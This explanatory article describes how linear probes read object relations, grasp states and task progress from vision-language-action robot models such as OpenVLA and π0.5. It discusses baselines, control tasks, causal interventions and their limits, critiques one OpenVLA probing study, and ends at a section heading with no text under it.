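# Probing vision-language-action models for object properties, spatial relations and action states

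## How VLA models work and what a probe reads from them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The model can then carry out a command such as "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate". But its output is only a list of motor targets, and an engineer cannot tell from these whether the network holds any information about where the bowl is.

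Since 2025, researchers have used probes to look for such information. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl, from the network's activations. These are the vectors of numbers that the network's layers compute as they turn an image into movement. If the probe succeeds on recordings it was not trained on, the fact is decodable. This does not show that the network's own processing made the fact easier to decode, that the robot acts on it, or that the network stores it in anything like symbols.

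### One control step in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained their probes on OpenVLA, a publicly downloadable model with seven billion parameters (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024, *OpenVLA*). At each control step, the model receives one picture of 224 by 224 pixels from a camera that faces the table. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, divide the picture into patches and compute a vector for each patch. DINOv2 supplies mostly spatial detail, while SigLIP supplies features closer to meaning. A two-layer network, the projector, then maps the joined vectors into the input space of Llama 2, OpenVLA's backbone language model. The words of the instruction enter the same space, so each piece of the picture or the instruction becomes a token with a vector of 4,096 numbers.

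Llama 2 passes these vectors through 32 layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to update every token's vector with information from other tokens, so a vector that began as a patch of black rim can later contain information about its surroundings. A probe can read the vectors at any of 33 layers, counting the initial embeddings as layer 0.

The backbone generates movements the way it generates text, one token at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, Kim and colleagues divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigned the bins to the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. OpenVLA outputs seven of these tokens per action, and software converts them back into numbers. The arm then moves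 a little, the camera takes a new image and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

OpenVLA carries nothing over from one cycle to the next. Each cycle, it receives a single image and the instruction, with no earlier frames and no proprioception (the robot's own reading of its joint, arm and gripper positions). If a probe can decode from OpenVLA's activations that the gripper holds the bowl, that information must come from the current image, perhaps from the way the fingers close on the rim, or from regularities that connect such images and instructions with grasping.

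### Models with an action expert

The second main design adds a separate network for the movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence favor this design because emitting tokens one by one is slow and arms need smooth, continuous commands. The company's own model π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines PaliGemma, a backbone of about two billion parameters, with a movement network of 300 million, called the action expert. Both have 18 layers. At each layer the expert's tokens can draw on the backbone's tokens, but not the reverse.

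The expert generates a chunk of 50 future actions at once by flow matching. It starts from random noise and improves the whole chunk in ten small steps:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is the chunk, o stands for the images, instruction and robot state, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), and δ is 0.1. During training, the developers blend recorded movements with noise, and the expert learns the direction v from the noise to the recording. Because information passes only from the backbone to the expert, a probe on π0.5's backbone reads activations that are unaffected by the half-finished chunk, though they may well contain what the expert needs to produce it.

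Chunks also affect how often the model produces new activations to probe. In *π0* (2024), which describes the predecessor of π0.5, arms that accept 20 commands a second execute 16 actions before the model processes another image. That takes 0.8 seconds, and if the bowl leaves the table in that time, there are no new activations to show it. OpenVLA produces new activations for every action.

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, which separates the parts further. Its action network, a diffusion transformer, takes features from the 12th layer of the backbone's language model, because the developers found that the model ran faster and the robots succeeded more often with middle layers than with the final one. The network produces 16 actions in four steps. *STAR* (2026), a paper on steering VLA models with proprioception, cites the later versions N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7.

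| Model | Camera images | Where the robot's state enters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | one | nowhere | one action, as seven tokens |
| π0 | two or three | action expert | chunk of 50 actions |
| π0.5 | several | backbone, as text tokens | chunk of 50 actions |
| GR00T N1 | one or more | diffusion transformer | chunk of 16 actions |

The third column matters for interpreting probe results. π0.5's backbone receives the hand's position as input, so a probe that recovers the position from the backbone may only be reading back that input. In π0, the image and text tokens have no access to the robot's state, so a probe restricted to them can only use information from the cameras.

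These entries describe the original models, and adapted versions can differ. The documentation for SGLang, a model-serving program, lists two camera images and an empty third slot for one version of π0.5 made for the LIBERO simulator. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes versions of π0.5 and GR00T trained with and without the robot's state. In LIBERO, this state consists of eight numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and two for the finger joints. OpenVLA-OFT, a later fine-tuning recipe for OpenVLA, adds the robot's state to the model's inputs.

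A model can also receive the state without depending on it much. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measures how much a robot's first action changes when the state input is corrupted and the images stay the same. π0.5's action changed by 0.019, no more than it varies from one random sample to the next, and OpenVLA-OFT's by at most 0.023, about 7 percent of a typical action. The action of X-VLA, which commands absolute hand positions, changed by 0.436. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), π0 retrained without state input came within 1.4 percentage points of the standard version on every LIBERO suite and beat it on three of the four. So a probe may find the arm's position in a model whose movements hardly depend on that part of its input.

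### Predicates, atoms and states

Before training a probe, researchers have to write down the facts they want it to find. Lu and colleagues borrowed the notation of symbolic planning. A predicate is a yes-or-no property or relation with empty places, such as on(x, y) or open(x). Filling the places with particular objects gives an atom, such as on(bowl_1, plate_1), which is either true or false at a given moment. The object state lists the truth values of all atoms about the objects. These atoms cover whether one object is left of, behind, inside or on top of another, and whether a drawer is open or a stove is turned on. The action state lists the truth values of atoms about what the robot is doing or should do next, using the predicates grasped(x) and should-move-towards(x). For one simulated table, the two lists together contain 236 atoms.

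The bowl task shows how the values change. At the start, on-table(bowl_1) and should-move-towards(bowl_1) are true. When the fingers close, grasped(bowl_1) becomes true. As the arm lifts the bowl, on-table(bowl_1) becomes false, and while the arm carries it, should-move-towards(plate_1) is true. At the end, on(bowl_1, plate_1) is true and both movement goals are false, but grasped(bowl_1) is still true because the gripper has not yet released the bowl.

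The atoms with "should" record which subgoal the researchers' rules prescribe at that moment, so a robot heading for the wrong bowl gets the same label as one heading for the right bowl. A probe for such an atom predicts the correct next step for the task, which may not be what the model is about to do.

The labels "open", "grasped" and "on" change within a single attempt, while an object's mass, material and fragility stay the same. A hundred frames of one attempt can therefore show a bowl in many positions but give only one example of a bowl's mass, and a probe could get that example right by recognising the bowl.

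### The probe itself

For yes-or-no labels Lu and colleagues used the formula

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector from one layer, W a matrix with one row per atom, b a list of offsets and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For the single atom on(bowl_1, plate_1) the probe multiplies each of the 4,096 activations by its own weight, adds the products and the offset, and predicts "true" if the total is above zero. In geometric terms it looks for a flat boundary in activation space with the "true" frames on one side and the "false" frames on the other. Giving every atom its own row keeps the problem manageable, since a classifier that had to pick one complete state from all combinations of n atoms would face 2^n classes.

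Training changes W and b and leaves the VLA model frozen. For each atom with true label y, it lowers the cross-entropy loss −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]. This loss is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. Lu and colleagues fitted two probes at each of the 33 layers, one for object states and one for action states.

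For positions, angles and other continuous quantities, the probe predicts Wh + b, with no sigmoid. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fits this probe by minimising the squared error. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear form to estimate how far a robot has got through its task.

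A layer computes one vector for every token, but the formula takes a single h. Buurmeijer and colleagues use mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all N tokens, x = (1/N) Σ Xᵢ. Bhardwaj and colleagues do the same. The average has the same length however many images the model takes, but a detail that appears in only one token's vector enters it with weight 1/N. Buurmeijer and colleagues assume that most of the relevant information survives. The alternative is to use the vector of one token, in which case the choice of token matters. In Llama 2, a token can use information only from tokens that come before it, so only the last position has access to the whole input. In π0.5, the image, instruction and state tokens can all use information from one another. Lu and colleagues do not specify which token their 4,096 numbers come from, which makes their results harder to compare with those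 from pooled vectors.

A probing study also needs to specify when it records activations. For models that emit action tokens, Buurmeijer and colleagues record them during the first pass, before the model has generated any action tokens. For models with an action expert, they probe only the backbone.

Researchers test probes on data held back from training. Buurmeijer and colleagues hold back 10 percent of their data. Lu and colleagues hold back whole episodes, so that neighbouring frames from one attempt never appear in both the training and test data. For yes-or-no labels, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Lu and colleagues average accuracy over all atoms of a predicate, so their figure for "on" combines "bowl on plate" with every other pair they track, easy or hard. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority baseline, the score from always guessing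 the more common label.

For continuous quantities the score is R², the share of variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

with ȳ the mean of the true values. Suppose the height of the hand varies with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 1 centimetre. Then R² is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. A probe that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and on new data a bad one can fall below that.

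### LIBERO and the source of the labels

Most of this work needs a simulator to supply the true values that probes try to predict. LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, simulates a robot arm doing household tasks. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 50 human demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Spatial keeps the same objects but changes their layout, so its instructions differ only in where the black bowl is, for example "between the plate and the ramekin". LIBERO-Object changes the objects, and LIBERO-Goal changes what the robot should do in a fixed scene. LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with varied objects, layouts and goals. After separate fine-tuning on each suite, OpenVLA completed 84.7 percent of attempts on Spatial and 53.7 percent on Long. π0 reached 96.8 percent on Spatial and 87.6 percent on Long.

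Kim and colleagues replayed the 2,000 demonstrations and discarded those that failed, which left 1,693. *Blackout vs. Freeze* reports the same number of training episodes, with 273,465 frames, or roughly 160 per episode. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the frame count overstates the effective size of a probing dataset.

The simulator tracks where every object is, so a program can label the data. Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions that compute the truth value of each atom at every step while OpenVLA controls the arm. They then paired these values with the activations from the same step. Thresholds in such functions determine borderline cases, such as how far above the table a bowl can be and still count as on it. Outside simulation, robot logs still provide arm positions and commands, but labelling a relation between two objects usually requires a human annotator or another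 vision system.

### Earlier probes for states of the world

Lu and colleagues took their approach to extracting changing states from a study of language models, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). Li, Nye and Andreas gave models short texts describing changes, such as instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and trained probes to predict each object's state after the events so far.

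Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves without showing it the board, then probed it for the content of each square. Small nonlinear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did well, but linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the choice of labels was the problem, and that linear probes also do well when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

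When a probe detects in layer 20 of a VLA model that a bowl is on a plate, it may be reading information that was almost as easy to read from the vision encoder's output, because the camera image already shows the relation. The Othello transformer, by contrast, had to compute the board position from a list of moves.

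## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

Suppose a probe predicts on(bowl_1, plate_1) from a VLA model's activations with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers might draw any of four conclusions, in rising order of strength:

1. A probe can read the fact from the activations.
2. The model's own processing made the fact easier to read than it was in the input.
3. The policy uses the fact to choose its movements.
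4. The model stores the fact symbolically, in one format that works across objects and keeps track of which object plays which role.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, a policy can use the position of the robot's hand without any layer having to compute it, because the policy received that position as an input.

### Reading the fact from the activations

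In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends first on how often the fact is true. If the bowl is on the plate in 50 of 1,000 frames, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers "false" is right 95 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent, because that score averages the probe's accuracy on frames where the fact is true and its accuracy on frames where the fact is false.

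| Probe | True frames right (of 50) | False frames right (of 950) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Working probe | 40 | 900 | 94.0% | 87.4% |

When a fact is rarely true, a probe that always answers "false" can have higher accuracy than one that has learned something. This problem is common with object states. A bowl rests on one thing at a time, so most "on" atoms are false in most frames. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true frame a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however rare the fact is.

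The choice of test data matters as much. Holding back whole episodes, as Lu and colleagues did, helps but is not enough, because the 50 demonstrations of one LIBERO task share their objects and much of their layout. A probe can therefore learn that in this scene, with the arm in that corner, the bowl is usually on the plate. Only testing on objects and layouts absent from the training data can expose such a shortcut. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, faced a similar problem with 355 pairs of construction-site images. Each pair shows the same scene, with a worker near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Zhou kept the two images of each pair together when splitting the data, so that a probe for "near" could not succeed by recognising the scene.

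In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) call a probe's success on data like its training data "weak decodability". For "strong decodability", the same probe must also be correct after researchers change the part of the input that the fact depends on. Their example is a probe for the height of whichever object the instruction names. If every training instruction named the red mug, the probe may output the red mug's height whatever the instruction says. Researchers can test this by changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl", keeping the picture the same and checking whether the probe outputs the bowl's height.

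A probe may also succeed because of what it learned during its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. Its control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag fixed, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo was not trained to predict these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

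A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points). VLA studies that look for the "best" layer by accuracy alone could likewise choose a less selective one.

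When probing a robot's model, researchers need a control that tests for the shortcut the probe could be using. If the label is mass, they could call each object "heavy" or "light" at random. A probe that learns these labels as easily as the real ones may be recognising objects rather than detecting mass. If the label changes during an episode, the probe is more likely to be using elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a similar case, in which probes read states along a language model's chain of reasoning and the outcome they predict is more common at early positions. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict them. The real probes outperform this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. The same design, with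 time steps in place of positions, would test whether a probe for "the gripper holds the bowl" detects more than how far the episode has progressed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used a simpler control on a VLA model, shuffling all the labels. Even their most flexible probes did far better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, which rules out pure memorisation. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the arm's position, so a probe that only tracked the arm would also do better on the true labels.

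Control tasks have critics. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers measuring how much information activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random tags, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words but are less clearly applicable to whole sentences, because how to build them is less clear. The state of the objects on a table is more like a sentence in this respect. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same data, and no particular value counts as a pass.

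A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail because the activations encode the information nonlinearly.

### Making the fact easier to read

Let X be everything the model receives at one control step: the images, the instruction and, in some models, the robot's state. Let Z be the fact and H the activations that the backbone computes from X. Then

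I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality: computing something from X cannot add information about Z that X lacked. Pimentel and colleagues used it to show that the vectors of BERT, a language model, tell an ideal reader no more about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Likewise, if a box hides the bowl from every camera, no layer of a VLA model can recover where it is. The model may produce a good guess because bowls usually stood on plates in its training data, but an ideal reader of the same image could make that guess too.

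The inequality compares what ideal decoders could extract with unlimited data and computing power. It still allows a network to make a fact easier for a linear probe to detect without adding any information. A linear probe is trained on a few hundred episodes and can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. No weighted sum of pixel brightnesses detects "the bowl is on the plate" when the bowl can be anywhere in the picture, but a weighted sum of later activations might.

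How to measure ease of access is less settled, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a more formal definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so that a fact which takes a complicated probe to read costs more. Most studies do something simpler and train the same kind of probe on other inputs:

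| Input to the comparison probe | What equal performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw embeddings, before the backbone's first layer | The backbone added no ease of access |
| Activations of an untrained network | The architecture and the input suffice without training |
| Features from an outside vision encoder | Ordinary visual training makes the fact just as readable |
| Proprioception alone | The probe may be reading the arm's position |
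| Elapsed time alone | The probe may be reading how far the episode has got |

"Raw" embeddings are already heavily processed. In OpenVLA, they have passed through the vision encoders SigLIP and DINOv2. If a probe on these embeddings (layer 0) matches one on a later layer, the encoders alone can explain the accuracy, and the result is no evidence that the 32 layers of Llama 2 contributed to it.

An untrained network can be a strong baseline because random weights preserve much of the input and mix it into thousands of numbers, among which a linear probe can often find a useful combination. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe on a BERT with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with several randomised copies. Twenty are enough for a significance test at the usual 5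 percent level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. For a VLA model, researchers could also randomise the backbone and keep the trained vision encoder to isolate what the backbone's training contributed.

Features from a separate image encoder can be a strong baseline. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) probed the vision-language model LLaVA-Next for the main object in a photograph. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the features of specialised image encoders. The object's category was still decodable from the language model, but the comparison provides no evidence that it was easier to decode there than from good image features.

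Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already achieves, the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared probes of the Othello transformer with a floor that uses which player placed each disc but ignores all later flips. The linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" had scored 0.74, below the floor's 0.80, so its accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond disc placement. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92 percent of the headroom. Probes for the age, gender, education and economic status of a chatbot's users did much worse on this scale. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, but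 simple classifiers using counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98.

For a VLA model, suppose the finger joints and elapsed time together predict grasped(bowl_1) with a balanced accuracy of 0.95. A probe that scores 0.96 recovers only a fifth of the headroom between that floor and a ceiling of 1. A probe for the position of π0.5's hand has no headroom above proprioception, because the input already contains that position. A floor that is too low makes the probe's result look better than it should, so Garg asks researchers to choose the comparison before they see the probe's score.

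### Using the fact to act

Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, and the probe plays no part in moving the arm. Belinkov regards this separation between probe and model as a main limitation of the method. A robot policy can encode a fact without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could read the newly requested object from policies whose arms mostly reached for the previously requested one. To find out whether a policy uses a fact, researchers have to intervene on the activations and watch what the robot does.

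**Removal** deletes the fact and checks whether behaviour suffers. If w is the probe's weight vector, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ is zero in every frame, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the bowl is doing. A newly trained probe may still find the same information along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal on BERT until no linear probe clearly beat the majority baseline. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead, because any damage to the activations can hurt performance.

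High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In experiments on BERT, a probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59.3 percent, yet removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing information about coarse parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7 percent.

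Repeated removal can also destroy too much information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment for grammatical dependencies in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The procedure took 779 projections, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 8.7 percent. The same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7 percent, so the fall was not evidence that BERT used dependencies. A gentler method, which needs one direction per category, used 41 directions. It lowered accuracy to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for random directions, which supports the claim that BERT used dependencies.

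Even if removing a fact from the policy's activations doesn't change the robot's behavior, the policy may still use that fact. It may get the same information another way, for instance through proprioception or another camera. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such redundancy as a general problem for causal methods. Linear removal also leaves any nonlinear encoding of the fact intact.

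**Steering** changes the fact's apparent value. Bhardwaj and colleagues add just enough of the probe's direction to move its reading from the true value z to a chosen value z*:

h′ = h + ((z* − z) / ‖w‖²) w

If z is the mug's height, the test is whether the model now produces the same movements as it would for a mug that really stood higher. This is stricter than checking only whether the arm's movements changed.

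Steering along a probe's direction may work poorly even when the model uses the fact. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes a probe that perfectly separated two kinds of reasoning step in a language model, with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.235 tool uses, while steering along the difference between the two kinds' average activations, scaled to the same length, left 0.235. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a possible reason. Some of the features that a probe relies on also drive the model's output, and deleting these often flips the output. Deleting features that matter only to the probe changes the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Failure to steer a model along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the fact.

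Successful steering can also be hard to interpret. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects in language models generally grow with the intended effect. If a robot arm slows down after a strong edit to the model's activations, it may be responding to the encoded fact or to damage. Comparing the result with edits of equal size in random directions helps to tell the two apart. Strong edits can also produce activations that never occur in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives constructed examples in which such activations switch on otherwise inactive pathways and still produce the expected behaviour.

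**Injection** copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the bowl is on the left in the recorded run and on the right in the current one. If the arm reaches left after the swap, the copied activations were sufficient to redirect it. Their values come from a real run, so they are less artificial than those of a strong steering edit. But they also carry everything else that differed between the runs, including the arm's pose and the stage of the task, so the two runs should differ only in the bowl's position. If the swap replaces every image token before the first layer, it amounts to showing the model another picture, and a change in behaviour would show only that the policy depends on its camera images.

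Researchers can narrow the swap to a single direction, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can mislead. Suppose a model has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 when the bowl is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. Activation b controls the arm but stays at 0 in all normal runs. Replacing the right-hand run's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the left-hand run's component changes (a, b) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The arm moves because b has changed, so the model seems to keep the bowl's position along the diagonal, even though neither activation carries that position to the arm in normal runs.

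### Storing the fact symbolically

In planning notation, the atoms on(bowl_1, plate_1) and on(mug_1, tray_1) share the predicate "on", and the order of the objects determines which one is on top. A probe like that of Lu and colleagues cannot show that a VLA model's representations share this structure, because it gives each atom its own 4,096 weights. It could read every "on" atom correctly even if the model used an unrelated pattern for each pair of objects.

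Testing whether a model represents "on" in the same format for different objects requires a single probe that takes the vectors of any two objects. Researchers train it on some pairs and apply it, without retraining, to objects that were not in those pairs. If the probe is still accurate, many shortcuts can be ruled out as explanations. When Garg re-examined probes for whether a statement is true, word patterns learned from statements about numbers were useless on Spanish–English translations (0.49 accuracy), while the probes reached 0.97.

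The other test swaps the objects' roles, for example by comparing a red block on a blue block with a blue block on a red one. A model that represents only "red block, blue block, stacked" would produce the same activations for both, so a probe could do no better than 50 percent at telling them apart. This failure may never show up in ordinary task data, because if bowls go on plates but never the reverse, detecting contact between the two is enough to get the right answer. The failure is plausible, since the studies that Zhou reviews found that vision-language models often detect which things are present but not how they are arranged.

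A probe could pass both tests even if the model had no separate code for the predicate "on". Suppose the model encodes the height and position of every object. The probe could then compute "on" from the difference between two objects' coordinates. This would work for new objects, and swapping the blocks would reverse the sign of the height difference.

### What a monitor needs

Most of these limits may not matter for probes used as monitors. Lu and colleagues read states from OpenVLA so that another program could track what the robot was doing. The readings have to be correct for this purpose, but it doesn't matter whether the policy uses the same information. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not steer π0.5 with their progress probe, but the probe still detected stalled attempts.

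Zhou's construction-site study supports the reply. Probes distinguished scenes where the worker was near the excavator from scenes where the worker was far away, with an AUROC of 0.82 in one model and 0.91 in the other, but both models classified most of the far scenes as hazardous. Because the first model made poor use of the distance information it encoded, Zhou could improve it by making its decision depend on the probe's reading. The share of safe scenes it classified correctly rose from 0.36 to 0.58, with no loss in the share of hazards it caught.

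A probe is useful as a monitor only if its readings stay correct when something goes wrong. A probe that infers grasped(bowl_1) from elapsed time will do well on successful demonstrations, but it will still report a grasp when the gripper has closed without catching the bowl. Tests of a monitor should therefore include failed attempts and a comparison with a separate vision model that receives the same camera images. If the monitor is meant to warn which object the arm will take next, its labels should come from the object the arm then took rather than from the instruction.

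## Reading object and action states from OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues, at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, built their probes to connect OpenVLA to a cognitive architecture, a program that controls a robot by reasoning over explicit statements such as grasped(bowl_1). A VLA model can follow many different commands, but it performs badly with a new camera angle, different lighting or unfamiliar objects, and engineers cannot see why it fails. A cognitive architecture applies its rules dependably but can do only what its programmers have specified. To combine the two, the team had to translate OpenVLA's activations into statements the architecture could use. They used linear probes because OpenVLA outputs only movements and cannot be questioned in words, as a language model can.

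They hypothesized that early layers would mainly encode object states, since these layers might contain basic visual and spatial properties. They expected later layers to encode action states, because by then the network has combined the image with the instruction to plan a movement.

### Fifty successful runs

The team combined each predicate with every object, or pair of objects, to which it could apply.

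| | Predicates about two objects | Predicates about one object | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object state | behind, in-front-of, left-of, right-of, on, inside | on-table, open, turned-on | 224 |
| Action state | none | grasped, should-move-towards | 12 |

The paper does not give the number of atoms for each predicate, but the four directional predicates probably account for most of them. The scenes contain two black bowls, a plate, a ramekin, a box of cookies, a stove and a cabinet. These seven objects form 42 ordered pairs, which would make 168 directional atoms. Many of these are redundant, because if a bowl is left of the plate, the plate is right of the bowl.

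All the data came from LIBERO-Spatial, for which a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA was available to download. The team ran OpenVLA on each of the ten tasks until it had succeeded five times, then used their detector functions to label the resulting 50 episodes. They don't report a frame count, but if the runs were about as long as LIBERO's human demonstrations, there were roughly 8,000 frames.

They split the data by episode and removed every atom that was true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the training frames. They did not balance true and false examples among the remaining atoms or scale the activations. They trained two probes at each of the 33 layers, for a total of 66.

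Lu and colleagues write that they filtered out on-table and turned-on because the atoms never change. This makes sense for turned-on, since the stove stays off in all ten tasks. But in their own example of a labelled run, on-table(bowl_1) goes from true to false when the arm lifts the bowl, so it should easily pass the filter. Perhaps they dropped the whole predicate because most of its atoms were constant. The paper also does not report how many of the 236 atoms were left, so a reader cannot tell which atoms make up each average.

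### Above 0.90 at most layers

Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object and action states. It was clearly lower at layer 0 for every predicate. Object states were no easier to read in early layers than in late ones, so the results supported neither hypothesis.

The team present the accuracies for the nine remaining predicates as a heatmap, with one column each, and don't state the accuracy for any individual predicate in the text. Seven of the predicates describe the object state: behind, in-front-of, left-of, right-of, on, inside and open. The other two are grasped and should-move-towards.

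Without turned-on, open(container) is the only object property in the experiment, although the abstract lists "object properties" among what the probes uncover. Even this property may hardly have been tested, because no task requires the robot to open or close anything. The label probably differs only between tasks. The drawer has to be open in the task where the bowl starts inside it, so a probe could get the label right by recognising that task.

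### How much of the accuracy is guessing

Lu and colleagues report no majority baseline. One is still needed despite their filter, because an atom that is true in only 2 percent of frames passes it.

The task design allows a rough estimate of the score from guessing. The figures below assume that all runs are equally long, that the gripper closes on the bowl halfway through, and that the same bowl is always the target.

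| Atom | When it is true | Share of frames | Accuracy of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(drawer) | throughout one task in ten | about 10% | about 90% |
| inside(target bowl, drawer) | in the first half of one task in ten | about 5% | about 95% |
| on(target bowl, plate) | at the very end of each run | a few percent at most | over 95% |
| grasped(target bowl) | in the second half of each run | about 50% | about 50% |

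An accuracy just above 0.90 may therefore be no better than guessing for "open" and "inside", but it would be a large improvement for "grasped". Even if the two bowls took turns as the target, each "grasped" atom would be true in about a quarter of frames, so always guessing "false" would score only about 0.75. The "grasped" result is the best evidence in the experiment that a probe can read anything from OpenVLA.

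The relation that defines success, on(bowl_1, plate_1), may be missing from the results. In the last frame of the team's example, the bowl is on the plate and the gripper is still closed around it. If recording stopped at that moment, the relation would be true in only one of about 160 frames, or 0.6 percent, and the filter would have removed it.

Per-frame accuracy is also a poor measure of timing, which matters for following a task. In a 160-frame run, a probe that detects the grasp six frames late is still right on 96 percent of frames. But OpenVLA produces only about six actions a second, so the detection comes about a second late.

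The F1 score can reveal weaknesses that accuracy hides. It combines the share of a probe's "true" predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe detects, so a probe that always predicts "false" scores zero. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses F1 to evaluate probes on language models that write plans, including plans for stacking blocks. On the block-stacking problems, the probes did well for most predicates but poorly for on(x, y), and predicates with fewer places generally scored higher. Six of the seven object predicates in the OpenVLA experiment have two places. The comparison is loose, because the planners had to infer the blocks' positions from text while OpenVLA receives a picture, but it shows why an average over all atoms is a poor substitute for scores that penalise constant guessing.

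### What the probes could use instead of the scene

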